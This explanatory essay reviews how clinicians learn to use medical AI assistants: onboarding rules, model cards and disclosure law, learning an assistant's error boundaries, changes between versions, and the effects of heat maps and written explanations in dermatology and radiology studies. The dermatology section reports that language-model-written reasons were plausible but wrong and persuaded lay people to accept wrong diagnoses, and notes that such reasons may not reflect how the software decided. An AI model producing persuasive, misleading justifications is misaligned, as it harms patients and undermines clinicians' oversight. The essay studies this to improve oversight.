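An experiment could give every pathologist the same assistant and the same instructions for the interface, and randomly choose who also gets the rule. With enough pathologists, both groups would include similar numbers of keen or careful people. The number of people matters more than the number of slides, since each person either gets the introduction or doesn't. Seventeen pathologists would be too few to reliably detect a difference of a few points. A third group could receive the facts about training data and accuracy without the rule, to test whether turning the facts into advice makes the difference.

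Trials of medical AI assistants have generally randomised access to the assistant and not the introduction to it. In a trial in Lahore, for example, the doctors took a 20-hour course on AI before the experiment began, so the results can't show what the course contributed.

Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tested a way of introducing people to an AI outside medicine in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their software searched for kinds of cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and described each kind in a sentence. Online participants then practised on examples before working with the AI. Practice made them about 5% more accurate at spotting traffic lights in blurred road scenes, but did not clearly improve their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Participants who saw advice about when to rely on the AI but had not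 practised did worse than those who got no advice.

The last result should worry anyone who plans to give clinicians only a rule printed on a card, although spotting traffic lights is very different from grading a biopsy, and online participants have no professional judgment to defend. The result also fits the complaint of the pathologist who couldn't absorb the material before using the assistant. One of the Dutch clinicians Mingels interviewed similarly suggested that doctors would remember a presentation better if they could use the model the same day.

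### Model cards, Model Facts and rules of action

Most developers who document a medical model use a standard format. Google researchers devised the Model Card, which covers a model's training data, intended uses and performance in one or two pages. Model Facts, the version for clinicians, is intended to explain "how, when, how not, and when not" to use a model's output.

Such documents can prevent a kind of error that Google's rule would not address. Mingels gives the example of INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of recurrence in patients who have completed curative treatment for breast cancer. In one study, researchers used it to guide the choice of primary treatment, and the resulting recommendations were inadequate. The tool may have worked as its developers intended, but it was used on the wrong patients. A clear statement of the intended population, read before using the tool,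 could have prevented this.

The documents are less helpful for individual cases. Mingels cites a study in which people did not understand the performance table in Model Facts. The AI experts in the Dutch interviews complained that developers often fill in the limitations sections too vaguely. A warning that a model "may perform less well in some populations" does not tell a clinician what to do.

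Mingels showed participants three formats, and none satisfied them by itself. They found Model Facts short and practical, but it left out the size of the training population, who was excluded from it and how unevenly it was spread across categories. TRIPOD-AI, the checklist for academic papers, had those details but took longer to read. One clinician would choose TRIPOD-AI for background and Model Facts for applying the model in the clinic. The participants suggested arranging the information in layers inside the software, with a summary shown first and the details a click away.

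Some of the AI experts wanted to go further and have the software refuse to make predictions for patients outside its intended population. The clinicians were divided. Several expected to tire of pop-up warnings and ignore them, and some thought clinicians should still decide whether a model suits a patient. A hard age limit, for example, could exclude a 72-year-old who is fitter than many people of 60. But the case for leaving the choice open is weakened by the fact that a clinician who makes such exceptions is relying on the model where nobody has tested it.

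Cai and colleagues suggest that model cards should turn detailed figures into explicit strategies. A developer can do this only after comparing the model with the people who will use it, and none of the standard formats includes that comparison. A rule also covers very little. Google's applied to only one of the four borders between grade groups, and only in one direction. It would need rechecking whenever the model changed or a hospital's pathologists graded differently from those in the original comparison. The longer document is still necessary, partly because someone has to use it to decide whether the hospital should have the assistant at all.

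### What developers must disclose by law

The most detailed US federal duty of this kind is about to end. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified electronic health record software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these include who built and funded the tool, its intended population, its known risks, its training data, and how its developers validated it and plan to monitor it. Officials call the result a model card. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes.

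On October 26, 2026, the health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that abolishes the requirement from December 28, so it is still in force in early December. The rule also ends developers' obligation to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Pennic (2026) writes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will no longer have to build and maintain the screens that show clinicians where a tool's training data came from.

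ONC originally planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, it removed 14. It kept its plan to drop model cards. In the proposal, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, as the law firm Reed Smith noted in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In the final rule, it added that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

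A large majority of the public comments on model cards opposed removing them. In a February letter, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels and argued that they can reveal a tool's potential for biased or incorrect conclusions. Other commenters said that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, rather than clinicians at the bedside.

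ONC's observation about clinicians is plausible, since the Dutch clinicians predicted the same about disclaimers and Google's pathologists got little from raw performance figures. But it shows only that the cards didn't help clinicians at the bedside. A hospital writing its own rule of action would have to start from the kind of facts the cards contain, and from December 28 it will have to negotiate for them. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and requiring them again with every update. Large hospitals may manage this, but small ones have less bargaining power and fewer people to read the disclosures.

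The change does not directly affect an assistant like Google's, which analyses images of tissue. Such software is a medical device in the United States, and the FDA requires device makers to provide labelling on intended use, hazards and precautions. In 2016, Congress exempted some other decision-support software from device regulation, provided clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This gives developers a legal reason to offer some explanation of individual recommendations, whether or not it improves decisions. Many predictive tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review, and Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for them.

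European Union regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics already require manufacturers to supply instructions for use that cover the product's intended purpose, intended users, performance, and limitations or remaining risks. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds more specific duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI diagnostic devices. Article 13 requires developers to disclose a system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also give users the information they need to interpret its output.

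Those duties do not yet bind makers of medical devices. The Act as adopted applies them from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. Since February 2025, the Act has also made developers and hospitals responsible for their staff's AI literacy, a duty the Commission has proposed to soften. Mingels considers the information and teaching needs identified in the Dutch interviews directly relevant to that duty. Article 13 comes closer than any American rule to describing a good introduction, but a developer could comply fully without comparing the system's errors with those of the clinicians who will use it.

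## Learning where the assistant errs, and relearning when it changes

Google's introduction gave pathologists one rule, for the border between two grades. Clinicians have to discover most of an assistant's other weaknesses by working with it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases an assistant gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. If a slide-reading program fails only on crushed tissue, a pathologist who knows this can accept its grade on intact tissue and grade crushed tissue unaided.

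### What makes a boundary easy to learn

Bansal and colleagues used an online game to study how people learn an AI's error boundaries. Paid workers inspected box-like objects on an assembly line with an AI called Marvin, which labelled each object defective or not. A worker who accepted a correct label earned 4 cents, and one who accepted a wrong label lost 16. Workers could also press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so workers couldn't become good at inspecting and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

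Workers did learn where Marvin erred, though not smoothly. For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle. After a costly mistake, she began to override it on small red circles but still wrongly trusted it on small blue ones. She learned about those separately, made another mistake on a red one, and only after about 45 objects concluded that the colour didn't matter. Her early rule was too narrow. Other people generalise too far, like a pathologist who sees a program fail on crushed tissue and stops trusting it on any slide with a flaw.

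Workers scored higher when a single condition, such as "red and square", described all the errors than when they had to learn two conditions. Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features, because each error then had more possible explanations. Randomness in the errors also made learning harder. When Marvin failed on most objects of one kind and never on others, workers' choices improved with practice. When it failed on 85% of one kind and 15% of the rest, only about half of the workers chose correctly, and they barely improved.

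The last result matters most for medicine, because few real assistants' errors follow a clean rule. Bansal and colleagues note that people and software may have access to different features, so cases that look the same to a doctor can differ for the model. The errors of assistants built on language models may be even harder to learn. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, describe such systems as superhuman on some tasks and brittle on others, often for opaque reasons. They argue that mental models carried over from older software or human teammates don't fit these systems.

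The game is better evidence of which boundaries are harder to learn than of how long a clinician would take to learn them. Each version had only 25 workers. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which may make learning look easier than it is. Few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI error, according to *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper from July 2026.

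### Teaching the boundary

A clinician who learns by trial and error where the assistant fails makes some mistakes in diagnosing patients. Bansal and colleagues suggested explaining to users where it fails. Engineers already used decision trees to debug models, splitting cases by one feature after another to isolate groups with high error rates. A group such as "crushed tissue from small biopsies" could also go into a warning to pathologists.

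Later methods teach through examples, rules or both. Mozannar and two colleagues started with examples. They assumed that people who see an AI fail on one case will distrust it on similar cases, so they chose the practice cases whose lessons would carry over best. Participants answered practice questions with the AI's help and wrote their own guidelines for when to rely on it. Those who drew the right lessons did better afterwards. Mozannar's 2023 method, the one tested on traffic lights, adds rules that a language model writes.

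Examples show what an error looks like, but the learner has to work out how far the lesson extends, as the worker with the small circles did. A rule states how far it extends, but often vaguely. "Poor-quality slides", for example, could mean a tenth of a laboratory's work or half of it. A rule with two or three examples of cases it covers, and two or three of cases it doesn't, probably works better than a rule or examples alone, although nobody has shown this for clinicians. All these methods need many cases with known answers. To describe errors in terms pathologists use, a developer also needs labels for features such as crushing, and Google's team put off paying for those labels.

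### A better assistant and a worse team

A clinician's knowledge of where one version of an assistant errs may be wrong for the next. Suppose that version 1 errs on the 10 cases in 100 that have crushed tissue. A clinician who knows this accepts its answer on the other 90 and diagnoses those 10 alone, getting 8 right, so the pair gets 98 right. Version 2 gets every crushed-tissue case right and makes only 5 errors, but all 5 are among the 90 cases on which the clinician has learned to accept the assistant's answer.

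| | Version 1 | Version 2, old habit | Version 2, new habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that are right | 90 of 90 | 85 of 90 | 95 of 95 |
| Clinician's own answers that are right | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Score of the pair | 98 | 93 | 99 |

The team does worse with version 2, even though the assistant itself is better. Relying on what they learned about the earlier version's errors now lowers the clinician's score, since accepting every answer from version 2 would score 95. The 99 in the last column assumes that the clinician can recognise the new kind of error in advance and is right on 80% of those cases too.

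Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a measure of how far an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

In the example, compatibility is 85 ÷ 90, or 94%. That sounds high, but it still costs the pair five diagnoses in every hundred.

To test the effect, the researchers had workers judge 150 objects in the Marvin game, and raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through. For some workers, the new errors all lay inside the old boundary, so Marvin now failed only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These workers scored higher than those whose Marvin never changed. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously labelled correctly, and they scored lower than workers who kept the older, less accurate Marvin. Their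 scores settled again once they had learned the new boundary.

Standard training does not prevent such updates, because it takes no account of which cases the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger set always produced a better model, but compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also got right, ranged from 40% to 76%. It was lowest for one of the models predicting hospital deaths. A model trained on 200 examples is crude, so successive versions of a commercial product are probably more compatible.

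Training normally minimises a loss L, which grows as the model's answers get worse. Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty to this loss. The new loss is L + λD, where D is the same loss counted only on cases the old version got right, and λ sets the weight of D. With λ = 1, an error on one of those cases counts double. In the experiments, developers could often gain some compatibility with little drop in accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy more.

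Giving up much accuracy in a medical assistant would be hard to justify, because it would protect current users' habits but disadvantage patients whose clinicians start later and have no such habits. Retraining current users is usually the better choice, if it works.

### Whether experience corrects a wrong picture

Marvin's partners found out after every object whether they had chosen well. A clinician may learn the right answer months later or never.

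In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice an assistant getting worse without being told the correct answers. Between October 2023 and May 2024, 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, judged whether 40 recorded heart sounds were normal. The researchers edited the AI's recommendations by hand, so the results concern physicians rather than a particular model. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong.

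Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them judged each sound both before and after seeing the recommendation. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, so the decline came from the bad advice rather than from harder sounds. Judging first did not protect them. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

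Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so an accuracy of 58% means that participants rejected most of them. Yet only 6 of the 48 mentioned a decline in reliability afterwards, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. People can evidently reject many answers without concluding that the assistant has changed. Physicians' confidence in their own first judgments fell sooner than their trust in the system, so Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves instead of the system.

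The early decline would have been hard for anyone to notice. Suppose a physician is right on 80% of sounds alone and the assistant on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, they will disagree on 26% of sounds. If the assistant drops to 60%, they will disagree on 44%. Over ten sounds, disagreements would rise from two or three to four or five, which could easily be chance, and the physician can't tell who was wrong. It is more worrying that the physicians didn't recognise the assistant's total failure. But the experiment combined that failure with mismatched pictures, which may have confused participants as much as warned them.

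Seeing what happens to patients should help clinicians learn where an assistant errs. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), published in *PLOS Digital Health* in July, reports two online experiments in which 223 physicians treated imaginary patients with an invented disease. The task was treatment, not diagnosis, and involved no real model. The physicians were told that an AI had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a drug, but these labels were meaningless. They chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. After 60 patients, they rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100.

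| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

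The physicians acted on the labels and still believed them at the end. In the second experiment, they also credited a useless drug with a substantial effect.

This happened partly because the physicians' own choices made the labels look right. In the first experiment, an average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the true recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and 14 in the second. The "highly sensitive" patients did better only because more of them got the drug. The physician also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

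Physicians in the second experiment did not have this excuse for their ratings of the drug, since they left many patients untreated and 70% of those recovered. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which suggests that many physicians reported how often treated patients got better without comparing them with untreated ones.

It is unclear how much of this is specific to AI. Neither experiment had a group who saw the same labels from a human expert or a group who saw no labels, and the team's earlier study of internet volunteers found the same pattern without presenting the labels as an AI's. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be sensible for a doctor who knows nothing about the disease. They had not told participants whether the AI had been validated, and participants may have assumed it had. In DHInsights'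 *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), Vinas recommends training in critical thinking, which has reduced such illusions of cause and effect. Such training might teach physicians to look at untreated patients, but it can't teach them where a particular assistant errs.

Even immediate feedback may not be enough to teach clinicians where an assistant errs. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians judged 21 short written cases in August and September 2025. The researchers used GPT-4 to write the cases and recommendations, and deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct, and gained or lost points. If unanswered cases count as rejections,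 they accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones.

Participants could partly tell right recommendations from wrong ones. They made the right choice in 66% of cases, whereas accepting every recommendation would have been right in 48%, and they gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings before seeing the feedback. But the gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations did not clearly widen as they went along, perhaps because there was little to learn. No simple rule identified the wrong recommendations, so feedback could show participants that the AI was often wrong but not when. The sample was also mostly nurses, who don't usually make diagnoses alone.

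*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a small Japanese study from 2024, found no benefit from asking clinicians to stop and judge the assistant on each case. The ten physicians who did this correctly judged whether to trust the assistant 61.5% of the time. They diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for ten physicians who were not asked to do it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

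Experience can correct a wrong mental model, as the Marvin game shows, but the game had a clear error pattern and quick feedback, and players had no prior beliefs to overcome. Hospitals should not assume that clinicians will notice on their own when the pattern of an assistant's errors has changed.

### What to tell users at each update

A notice that accuracy has risen from 90% to 95% would be true of version 2 and would do harm, because it would encourage the clinician to go on accepting the 90 familiar cases. The clinician needs to know which habit to change. A better notice would read: "You can now rely on the assistant for crushed tissue. Check its grade on slides with heavy inflammation, where it has started to make mistakes." (Inflammation is an invented example.)

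To write this, the developer has to run both versions on the same cases and sort the results into four groups. In the example, both versions are right on 85 cases and both are wrong on none, while the new version corrects 10 of the old version's errors and makes 5 new ones. The new errors matter most to existing users, but overall accuracy doesn't show them.

Some developers already have the necessary data. In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a new version of a program that detects heart murmurs. According to Innolitics' *eMurmur Heart AI*, a summary of the agency's record, the company had to use paired data to show that the new version was no worse than version 1.0. This meant running both versions on the same recordings, so the company could count those that version 1.0 got right and the new version got wrong. There can be many such recordings even if the new version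 is no worse overall. The record also lists a predetermined change control plan, which lets a company make agreed kinds of changes without a new application for each, so users of such products should expect further updates.

The notice should include a few cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and users should practise on them before the new version goes live. Google's pathologists tended to forget written advice, so a reminder inside the software during the first weeks would also help. The notice should also give the frequency of the new errors, because clinicians can overreact to them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes studies in which trust collapsed after people saw errors, even though the system was performing as expected.

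Even if the developer finds no pattern in the new errors, users still need to know that the old rule no longer applies. In the example, a clinician would raise the pair's score from 93 to 95 just by no longer overruling the assistant on crushed tissue.

### How to notice that the picture is out of date

An assistant's errors can also change without an update, for instance when a laboratory buys a new scanner or starts to receive different patients. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such changes than physicians working under time pressure. The larger number of cases they can draw on supports this argument. The rise in disagreement from 26% to 44% would be hard to notice over ten cases, but over two hundred it would mean 88 disagreements instead of 52. To count disagreements, the hospital has to record what clinicians thought before they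 saw the assistant's answer.

A hospital can keep a fixed set of cases with agreed answers, including many of the difficult kinds, and run every new version of the assistant on them. This will catch a change in the software but not a change of scanner, because the stored images came from the old scanner. To catch that, the hospital needs recent cases.

It should also recheck some of the cases in which the clinician accepted the assistant's answer. Clinicians look hardest where they expect errors, so new errors elsewhere can go unnoticed for a long time. Similarly, the physicians treating "highly sensitive" patients seldom saw what happened without the drug. In the worked example, version 2 is wrong on 5 of every 90 accepted cases, so a second pathologist who rechecks 30 accepted cases at random has about an 82% chance of finding at least one error. Version 1 made no errors in accepted cases,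 so finding even one would be reason to look further.

A short quiz could measure what the clinician believes, which none of these checks does. Before seeing the assistant's answers, the clinician looks at a dozen recent slides and marks the ones they expect the assistant to get wrong. A clinician who still marks the crushed tissue after version 2 arrives hasn't adjusted to the update and needs more practice with the new errors.

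## Choosing what the assistant explains on each case

A pathologist who has learned that an assistant struggles with inflamed tissue still has to decide whether its grade for a particular inflamed slide is right. Many assistants offer a case-level explanation to help, such as a heat map or a paragraph of reasons. A good explanation would make clinicians more willing to accept the assistant's answer when it is right and less willing when it is wrong.

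Overall accuracy can't show whether an explanation helps a clinician tell the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation raises the share of its answers that a clinician accepts from 80% to 90%, for right and wrong answers alike. The clinician accepts 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones, so the clinician's accuracy rises by at least 6 percentage points, even though the clinician is no better at telling which answers are right. Asking the clinician to trust the assistant more could have had the same effect. Experiments are therefore much more useful when they separate the cases the assistant got right from those it got wrong.

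### What each format lets a clinician check

Grad-CAM, a common method for making heat maps, works on networks that scan an image for visual patterns. The last layers of such a network hold a set of coarse grids, one per pattern, which record how strongly each pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for the predicted diagnosis would change if a pattern became slightly stronger, and uses the result as that pattern's weight. The heat at any point is then

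heat = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + … (or zero, if the sum is negative)

where A₁ is the strength of the first pattern at that point and w₁ is its weight. The software stretches the grid over the image and colours it.

A clinician can check whether the hot area of a heatmap contains anything suspicious, but can't see what the network responded to there. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this the interpretability gap. If the lower left of a mole is hot and a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, they will assume the network used it. But the same area may also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, which networks sometimes learn to associate with melanoma.

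Software can also retrieve similar past images. The network reduces each image to a list of numbers, and the software searches a library of diagnosed cases for the closest lists. The dermatologist can compare the lesions by eye, but some systems display only images that share the predicted diagnosis. Suppose that seven of the ten closest matches are harmless moles and three are melanomas. If the network has predicted melanoma, the dermatologist sees only the three melanomas.

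A third approach is to name features that clinicians already use. For Chanda and colleagues' system, 14 dermatologists marked features such as grey patterns, or black dots at the edge, on 3,611 magnified images of moles and melanomas. The system learned to detect each feature and predicted melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features. It named the features on the screen and outlined where it had found them, so a dermatologist could check for them there. Dermatologists won't always agree on what is there, since clinicians' choices of features for the same image overlapped by only 0.28 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their overlap with the software was 0.27.

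Finally, a language model can write out reasons in prose. In some systems, the same model also makes the diagnosis. In others, an image classifier makes the prediction and a separate language model writes a justification for it, whether or not the prediction is right. Written reasons can connect a visible feature to a diagnosis, which a heat map can't do, and a clinician can check both the feature and the medical logic. But a clinician can easily read them without checking either. The reasons also may not describe how the software reached its answer.

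### Heat maps for a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and looked at their chest X-rays. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Each clinician was to see six vignettes with predictions from an image model, and about half also saw heat maps. The researchers deliberately biased the predictions for three of the six vignettes, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

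Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Ordinary predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. The difference of about 2 points between the biased predictions with and without heat maps could easily be chance, although the data are also consistent with heat maps restoring up to 7 points of the lost accuracy.

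According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80. This could have warned clinicians about the model's bias, but only if they noticed the highlighted bones, realised that bones don't reveal pneumonia, and guessed that the model was responding to the patient's age. Few clinicians have much practice at making such inferences. A plain sentence saying that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in very old patients would probably have been easier to use, but the experiment didn't include one.

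The result is still relevant even though image models have improved a great deal since 2022, because the researchers created the bias on purpose, and a clinician faced with a rarer error in a better model would have to work out what was wrong in the same way.

### Four formats, tested on lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared four formats for presenting an AI's output. Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin and saw the AI's prediction with one of four additions: its confidence, a heat map, similar images or written reasons. Image classifiers made the predictions, and GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that can process images, wrote the reasons. The similar images always had the same diagnosis as the prediction.

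The 623 lay participants each judged whether 12 images showed melanomas or harmless moles, and the AI was right on exactly 10 of the 12. Participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in percentage points for each format.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
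| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong, which suggests that the explanations mainly persuaded people to agree with the AI. Three dermatologists had rated the quality of the explanations. Even among the poorly rated ones, written reasons raised accuracy more than heat maps or similar images did when the AI was right, so lay people were apparently not responding to the quality of the reasoning. In one example, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and one of the written reasons was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues consider such explanations wrong but plausible to people without medical training. The texts often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see in the image.

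Written reasons still had the best overall result, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points on the images the AI got right and lowered it by 6.5 points on those it got wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, written reasons would give better overall results than the bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. So persuasive text will tend to look better in trials as assistants improve, even if it makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although a missed melanoma is much more dangerous than a false alarm about a mole. Most of the lay participants' improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

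The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in their top three diagnoses from a photograph, with no history or examination. Most of the images showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma, and the rest showed one of 30 others. The AI was right on about 79% of the images. Unaided, the physicians put the right diagnosis first for 11.5% of images and in their top three for 16.1%. The AI raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

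Physicians' first-choice accuracy rose by 25.8 points when they saw only the prediction and its confidence, and by 17.7 points when they also saw written reasons. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for MIT News, reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". That is true of the averages, but the 8-point gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and the data are consistent with anything from a 21-point disadvantage for written reasons to a 4-point advantage. A developer can reasonably conclude that adding written reasons didn't help physicians much, but not that it made them less accurate.

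### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most about 2 points, whatever the format. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the errors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall.

But physicians who were right on 11.5% of images had very few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Each saw about 2.5 images with a wrong prediction. If those images were as hard as the rest, the 153 physicians together would have given only about 44 correct answers on them without AI, or 11 for each format. The same calculation for the lay participants gives almost 870 correct answers that wrong advice could have changed.

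Accuracy also does not reflect most of the ways wrong advice could have influenced the physicians. If a physician was going to write eczema but changed it to the AI's equally wrong psoriasis, accuracy stays the same. To measure resistance to wrong advice, researchers need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

The physicians also resisted right advice. Anyone who copied the AI's prediction would have been right on about 79% of the images, but the physicians' first choices were right on only 33%. Their top three choices included the right diagnosis on about 60%, so they often listed the AI's diagnosis second or third. This looks more like general caution than an ability to spot errors. The caution was understandable because they didn't know how good the AI was, but it made them miss far more right diagnoses than wrong advice could have.

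Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who make a fairer comparison than lay people doing an easier task. They called participants "deferential" if they were wrong on every image the AI got wrong, and found a larger share of deferential participants among the students. But a person can meet this definition just by not knowing much dermatology. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right on 11.5% of images would have about a 74% chance of being wrong on every image the AI got wrong, and would then count as deferential. The larger share among students could therefore reflect more deference or less knowledge. The definition also partly explains another finding, that deferential participants had been less accurate without AI.

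The order of opinions made no difference to final accuracy. Half of the physicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's output, while the others saw the output first and later reconsidered with it hidden. More physicians were classed as deferential when they saw the AI's output first, especially when it included written reasons. In that case the share rose by 19 percentage points, or three or four people, since each combination of format and order had about 19 physicians.

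The best evidence for written reasons is that they helped physicians' confidence match their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written reasons, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. Physicians who know which of their answers are likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a dermatologist. For lay people, written reasons made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

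### Named features in melanoma diagnosis

Chanda and colleagues tested their named features in 2024 on 116 clinicians, who judged images of moles and melanomas in three phases: alone, with the AI's predictions, and with predictions and features. The classifier was a ResNet50, a standard image network, with an accuracy of 81%. (All accuracy figures for the melanoma studies are averages of sensitivity and specificity.)

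| | Alone | Prediction | Prediction and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI, all images | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The prediction clearly helped, but the features added less than a point, which could be chance. The features made clinicians trust the AI's decisions about 18% more and feel about 12% more confident in their own. Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often. The increase in agreement with wrong answers was not significant, but it was at least as large as the overall increase, so there is no sign that the features helped clinicians catch errors. Some agreement with wrong answers is inevitable when there are only two options, because a clinician who independently gets the same case wrong will give the same answer as the AI. In the final phase, the screen also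 showed when the AI was uncertain, but clinicians trusted those answers just as much as the others.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had a better result with an improved classifier in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. Between December 2023 and June 2024, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with predictions, then the same images again with explanations. Accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%, although this is a gain of less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

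In the first study, the software displayed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones. The new version displayed only the feature detected with the highest confidence. The researchers also used a better classifier and no longer asked participants to rate their confidence and trust. Any of these changes could account for the improvement. One well-supported feature is easier to check than a list of six, and I would expect a designer to try that first.

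The improvement may also have come partly from seeing the images twice, since the explanations always came in the second phase. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. The dermatologists are therefore less likely to have remembered individual moles, but they could still have become more practised or more tired.

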